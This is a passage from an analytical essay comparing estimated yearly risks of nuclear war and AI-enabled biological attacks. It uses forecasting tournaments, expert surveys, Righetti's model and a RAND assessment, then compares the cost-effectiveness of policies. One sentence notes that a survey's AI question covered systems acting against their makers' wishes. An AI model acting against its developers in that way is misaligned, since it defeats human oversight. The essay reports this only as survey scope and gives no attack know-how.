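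Floors also leave out deaths above the threshold, which may be most of the expected deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that one nuclear catastrophe in a hundred killed 2 billion people and one epidemic in a hundred killed 500 million. At the specialists' rate, such a war would come once in 40,000 years but add 50,000 expected deaths a year, twice the floor. Such an epidemic would add 15,000 a year to a floor of 300. Righetti's figures show the same gap, since his floor with AI help is 105 deaths a year but he reports 14,000 expected deaths.

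The tournament's superforecasters gave the same yearly chance to a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people and an engineered disease that kills at least 80 million. Any catastrophe that kills 800 million also passes the lower threshold, so they must have thought nuclear weapons at least as likely as engineered diseases to kill 80 million people in a given year. The specialists' answers don't allow such a ranking, because the specialists gave the engineered disease a higher chance than the nuclear catastrophe, but at the lower death toll.

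### The break-even chance of an AI-enabled attack

When both risks are measured with the same threshold, their floors are equal if their yearly chances are equal. The risk of an AI-enabled attack that kills at least 10 million people would therefore match the nuclear risk if its yearly chance were 0.25% (one in 400) using the specialists' median, or 0.05% (one in 2,000) using the superforecasters' median.

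None of the forecasts in the table gives the chance of such an attack. But dividing the break-even chance by the chance of any epidemic gives the share of epidemics that would have to kill more than 10 million people.

| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Share needed to match 0.25% | Share needed to match 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (2025 survey) | 83% | 17% |
| 1.05% (Righetti, with AI help) | 24% | 5% |
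| 1.3% (Righetti, with a new strain as well) | 19% | 4% |
| 1.5% (2025 survey, if AI passes the test) | 17% | 3% |

Righetti's range of death tolls implies that about 5% of epidemics would kill more than 10 million people. With AI help, his model gives about a 0.05% chance per year of an attack that deadly, which equals the superforecasters' nuclear figure and is a fifth of the specialists'. Without AI help, the chance is less than 0.01%. The third row shows his scenario in which AI also helps someone find a strain about as dangerous as Covid-19. The average epidemic in that scenario kills 10 million people, so one in five could plausibly kill more. The risk of such an attack would then be about equal to the specialists' figure for nuclear war.

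An equal chance of killing 10 million people doesn't mean equal expected deaths, because the average toll above that threshold may differ. The two risks have equal expected deaths when

chance of attack = chance of nuclear catastrophe × (average nuclear deaths ÷ average attack deaths)

Suppose nuclear catastrophes kill 100 million people on average and attacks above the threshold kill 25 million. The break-even chance is then 0.25% × 4, or 1% a year. If famine raised the nuclear average to a billion, it would be 10%. If nuclear catastrophes and attacks both averaged 100 million deaths, it would be 0.25%. These averages are invented, but published estimates of famine deaths differ by more than these averages do, and there have been very few huge epidemics to learn from. The break-even chance therefore depends more on assumptions about the worst cases than on any of the surveys.

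### What the 2022 tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists about AI, nuclear weapons and diseases between June and October 2022. Participants forecast alone, then debated in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. Williams, who also led the 2024 nuclear survey, reports that every group thought biological agents were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity or cause extinction.

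That ranking is weak evidence about AI-enabled weapons today. Participants did not know about chatbots that outscore virologists. The AI question covered any catastrophe AI might cause, including through systems that act against their makers' wishes. The organisers also feared that debating deadly pathogens would produce dangerous ideas, so they asked about them only in separate surveys. Teams therefore debated the nuclear forecasts for months but not the biological ones, and only seven biological specialists completed the final survey.

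The ranking for extinction is also less clear than Williams suggests. Those seven specialists put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 1.01%, while the 13 nuclear specialists put it at 0.55% for nuclear weapons. Earlier comparisons of the same two dangers include an informal survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008, estimates published by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong in 2015, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

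| Source | Outcome | Nuclear war | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 2.05% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | "Infinite impact" by 2115 | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Tournament, specialists in each field | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.55% | 1.01% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.012% |

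The estimates for pathogens are higher than those for nuclear war in four of the five rows, by a factor of two to 33. Only the superforecasters rated nuclear war higher. The tournament's pathogen figures include natural diseases, and none of the rows isolates the risk that AI adds.

The gap between the two risks is widest in Ord's estimates. He warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, but even if the nuclear figure were tripled and the pathogen figure cut to a third, pathogens would still be ahead, at 1.1% to 0.3%. However, he was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He gave nuclear war a low figure partly because there was no known scientific pathway from today's arsenals to extinction. A war that killed a billion people might not count as an existential catastrophe, so his ranking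 does not contradict the 10-million-death figures, which put nuclear war ahead.

Forecasters' accuracy on such questions has barely been tested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, which gives no reason to prefer either group's nuclear figure. Accuracy over three years also may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

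### Newer surveys and the RAND assessment

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel answered questions in May and June about the risk of catastrophe under different rates of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. The median AI expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 in the slow scenario and a 10% chance in the rapid one. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the median in the rapid scenario was 15%.

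That leaves about five percentage points for everything other than AI. In the slow scenario, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total risk of nearly 7%, again with about five points from other causes. These figures are rough because they combine medians. Five percent by 2100 is about 0.07% a year, which falls between the tournament's two figures for nuclear weapons alone. Nuclear war could therefore account for most of the non-AI risk, and AI exceeds all other causes combined only if progress is rapid.

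The AI risk in this survey covers much more than weapons. For a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, participants most often expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. The order might well change for a disaster that kills 800 million people, since an engineered disease could plausibly do that and a failed power grid probably could not.

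Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* asked 111 US national security professionals how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050, the same threshold as in the nuclear survey. The chance was put at 5% or more by 40% of them (5% over that period is roughly 0.2% a year). About half of the nuclear specialists surveyed in 2024 gave at least a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that large by 2045. The typical answer was therefore somewhat lower for AI, although the surveys asked different people and the AI question again covered more than weapons. The survey's partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI risk, so people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

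In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the RAND Corporation carried out for the Department of Homeland Security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI and nuclear war with pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, but does not put them on a single scale. It reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. An 80% chance over a century is equivalent to about 1.6% a year. The report calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

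Willis and colleagues deliberately rate the quality of the evidence instead of focusing on probabilities, and by that measure the two dangers differ a great deal. Scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well and have studied the indirect effects more than those of many other catastrophes. There is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for AI, and little evidence about deliberately engineered pandemics. Willis and colleagues expect nuclear and pandemic risk to rise over the next decade but cannot say with confidence how much the risk from AI will change. Their caution is reasonable, but a government dividing a budget still has to assume some numbers, at least implicitly.

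### Where the nuclear analogy holds

Makrehchi argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences. Both can cause irreversible harm worldwide, and both have peaceful uses that nobody wants to give up. AI is much less like nuclear technology in the features that have allowed governments to control nuclear weapons.

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, few enough to negotiate with one another. Righetti's model implies that about 124,000 people could carry out a biological attack without AI help and about 1.1 million could with it. Most would never consider an attack, but no government could negotiate with them or watch them all. The 2022 superforecasters thought non-state groups were a very small part of the nuclear danger, giving them a 0.02% chance of being the first to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed state or its ally by 2030, compared with 1% for Russia.

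Inspectors can measure fissile material, but AI has no close equivalent. Makrehchi suggests tracking computing power and controlling exports of sensitive capabilities, and advanced chips are scarce enough to make tracking partly workable. But that scarcity limits who can train the most powerful models, not who can copy a finished one, which takes almost no computing power. Manufactured DNA may be a closer match for uranium, since someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence has to obtain the DNA somewhere. The analogy is still loose, because many companies sell DNA and laboratories need it every day for ordinary research.

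Deterrence is weaker against a biological attack, because investigators may never trace an epidemic to its source. A government might still hold back from releasing a contagious disease because its own people would catch it. Tournament participants also said that biological weapons have little strategic value for a state, since nobody can aim them. Neither reason for restraint applies to a person who wants to kill indiscriminately.

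Countries can defend themselves against disease without threatening each other, for example with better ventilation and faster vaccines, whereas a missile shield makes a rival fear for its ability to retaliate. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from early 2024, Ord picks out cleaner indoor air and the genetic sequencing of samples from patients or waste water, which can detect a new disease before doctors recognise it. Both work against unfamiliar diseases and require little from the public.

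The time available to respond also differs. A president may have only minutes to judge a warning of incoming missiles. An epidemic takes weeks or months to reach most of its victims, so governments can act after it begins, though the disease may spread widely before anyone notices it.

Nuclear arsenals change slowly because silos, submarines and warheads take years to build, though Willis and colleagues note that human decisions can quickly alter the level of nuclear risk. With AI, the technology itself changes quickly. Most specialists did not expect a model to match a top team of virologists until after 2030, but one had done so by April 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear explosion, and Makrehchi doubts that treaty-making at that pace could keep up with software.

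The history of nuclear weapons is therefore a poor model for preventing AI-enabled attacks, but it is useful evidence that rival governments can agree to limit a dangerous technology when each can check that the other is complying.

### The case that nuclear war is the larger danger now

States already have the means to cause a nuclear catastrophe, with about 9,745 usable warheads, more than 2,000 of them on high alert, and crews trained to fire them. Causing an engineered epidemic still requires someone to complete a series of difficult steps, and no lone attacker is known to have done so. Biological terrorism killed nine people in the fifty years to 2019. In the one large laboratory trial, beginners with AI help completed the core tasks no more often than those without it.

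The surveys also support this view when compared at the same threshold. If one in twenty of the epidemics covered by the 2025 survey killed more than 10 million people, its estimate would fall from 0.3% to 0.015% a year, against the nuclear specialists' 0.25%. Some of those epidemics would start with laboratory accidents unrelated to AI. The worst nuclear wars could also kill billions through famine, though scientists disagree about how likely that is.

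The nuclear figure is only a median opinion about an event that has never happened, but the superforecasters' much lower 0.05% is still more than three times the epidemic figure. Nuclear risk would have to be below 0.015% a year, or about one in 6,700, to be the smaller of the two. If the Cuban missile crisis alone had a 2% chance of killing 10 million people, the average risk since 1945 was at least 0.025% a year, which is above that threshold. The danger may have fallen since the crisis, but recent evidence suggests otherwise. New START has expired, the wars over Iran continue to disrupt inspections, and several arsenals are growing. Ord also notes that funding for groups working to reduce nuclear danger collapsed after the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of it, withdrew.

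### The case that AI-enabled attacks are or soon will be larger

People who worry more about AI-enabled attacks can accept nearly all of this as a description of 2025. They argue that the comparison is changing quickly, and that most of the evidence about beginners comes from models now more than a year old. In the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 33% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. Just over half thought AI favoured attackers over defenders in biology and chemistry, while 12% thought defence was keeping pace.

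Righetti's model shows how the ranking of the two risks could reverse. If AI reached his two thresholds, the estimated risk from attacks by lone individuals and tiny groups would match the superforecasters' nuclear estimate. If AI also helped them find a more dangerous strain, the risk could match the nuclear specialists' estimate. His model leaves out states and larger terrorist groups, which would add to the total. In 2022, biological specialists already put the chance of an engineered disease that kills 80 million people at 0.18% a year, close to the chance nuclear specialists later gave for a nuclear war that kills 10 million.

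This argument depends on how many capable people would try, which nobody has measured. If willingness were ten times lower than Righetti assumes, the yearly chance of an attack with 10 million deaths would be about 0.005% even with AI help, a tenth of the superforecasters' nuclear figure. His thresholds also refer to AI help that works in a laboratory, which no published trial has found. Some of the security professionals similarly said that production and dissemination remain the bottleneck even if AI can design a pathogen. Others thought state programmes were the main threat because they can produce weapons on a large scale.

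AI-enabled attacks are therefore already the larger danger only if today's models give practical help close to Righetti's thresholds and capable people are at least as willing to carry out attacks as he supposes. The evidence supports neither assumption. The view that such attacks could become the larger danger within a few years is much easier to defend. It would be considerably stronger if a trial showed that AI greatly improves the laboratory success of people with some biological training, or if there were evidence that more such people are trying to make weapons. It would be weaker if repeated trials with newer models kept finding small effects.

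### What policies could achieve

The size of a risk does not determine where money does the most good. Williams and colleagues asked participants how much each of six policies would reduce the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, and how likely governments were to adopt it. The two most popular were a crisis communications network and failsafe reviews. The network would let leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk even after physical damage or a cyberattack. In a failsafe review, each nuclear-armed state would look for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake, and plan how to prevent them.

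| Policy | Specialists: cut in risk | Specialists: chance of adoption, and with $500 million | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption, and with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15%, rising to 25% | 15% | 10%, rising to 18% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 15%, rising to 30% | 10% | 7%, rising to 10% |
| All six policies | 50% | – | 42% | – |

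The $500 million would pay for efforts to persuade governments to adopt the policy. Specialists thought this spending would raise the network's chance of adoption by ten percentage points. A ten-point higher chance of a 25% cut in risk lowers the total expected risk by 2.5%. Applied to a 5% chance of at least 10 million deaths, that prevents at least 12,500 expected deaths, at about $40,000 each. The same calculation for failsafe reviews gives about $33,000 per death prevented. With the superforecasters' figures, the cost rises to about $420,000 for the network and $1.7 million for the reviews.

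Even the highest of these costs is well below the $8.75 million at which Righetti values a life. The calculation multiplies medians, which can be misleading, and assumes governments would keep a policy going once they adopted it. But it counts only 10 million deaths per catastrophe, so it may understate the benefit. If $500 million would change governments' minds as much as the participants expected, their estimates support spending much more on these policies.

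The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to estimate the yearly risk of an epidemic if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate was 1.25%, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models private and protected them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and if major economies required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They would remove much less risk if AI never gave non-experts that ability.

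Whether the epidemic measures or the six nuclear policies would prevent more catastrophes depends on whose nuclear estimate one uses. Cutting the epidemic risk by 0.85 percentage points would lower the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 10 million deaths by about 0.04 points, if one in twenty epidemics is that large. The nuclear policies would reduce the risk by about 0.125 points on the specialists' estimates, three times as much, but by about 0.02 points on the superforecasters'.

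Safeguards on AI models also have to be in place before a dangerous model spreads, because a company cannot recall a model once people have copied it. A government can still benefit from a hotline or a review set up years late. The specialists' forecast also assumes that every leading company complies. Saeri and colleagues asked AI experts a looser version of the question. The experts' estimate of the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 fell from 21% to 12% if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The survey did not specify those efforts, so participants may have pictured very different ones.

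Better defences against disease would be useful whether or not AI makes attacks easier. Tournament participants most often put the historical rate of epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, although many thought medicine had since lowered it. Almost all of those epidemics were natural. Faster vaccines and earlier detection would protect people from both natural pandemics and attacks. Nuclear civil defence has no comparable peacetime use, although the food stockpiles that Willis and colleagues list among its measures could also help after a crop failure.
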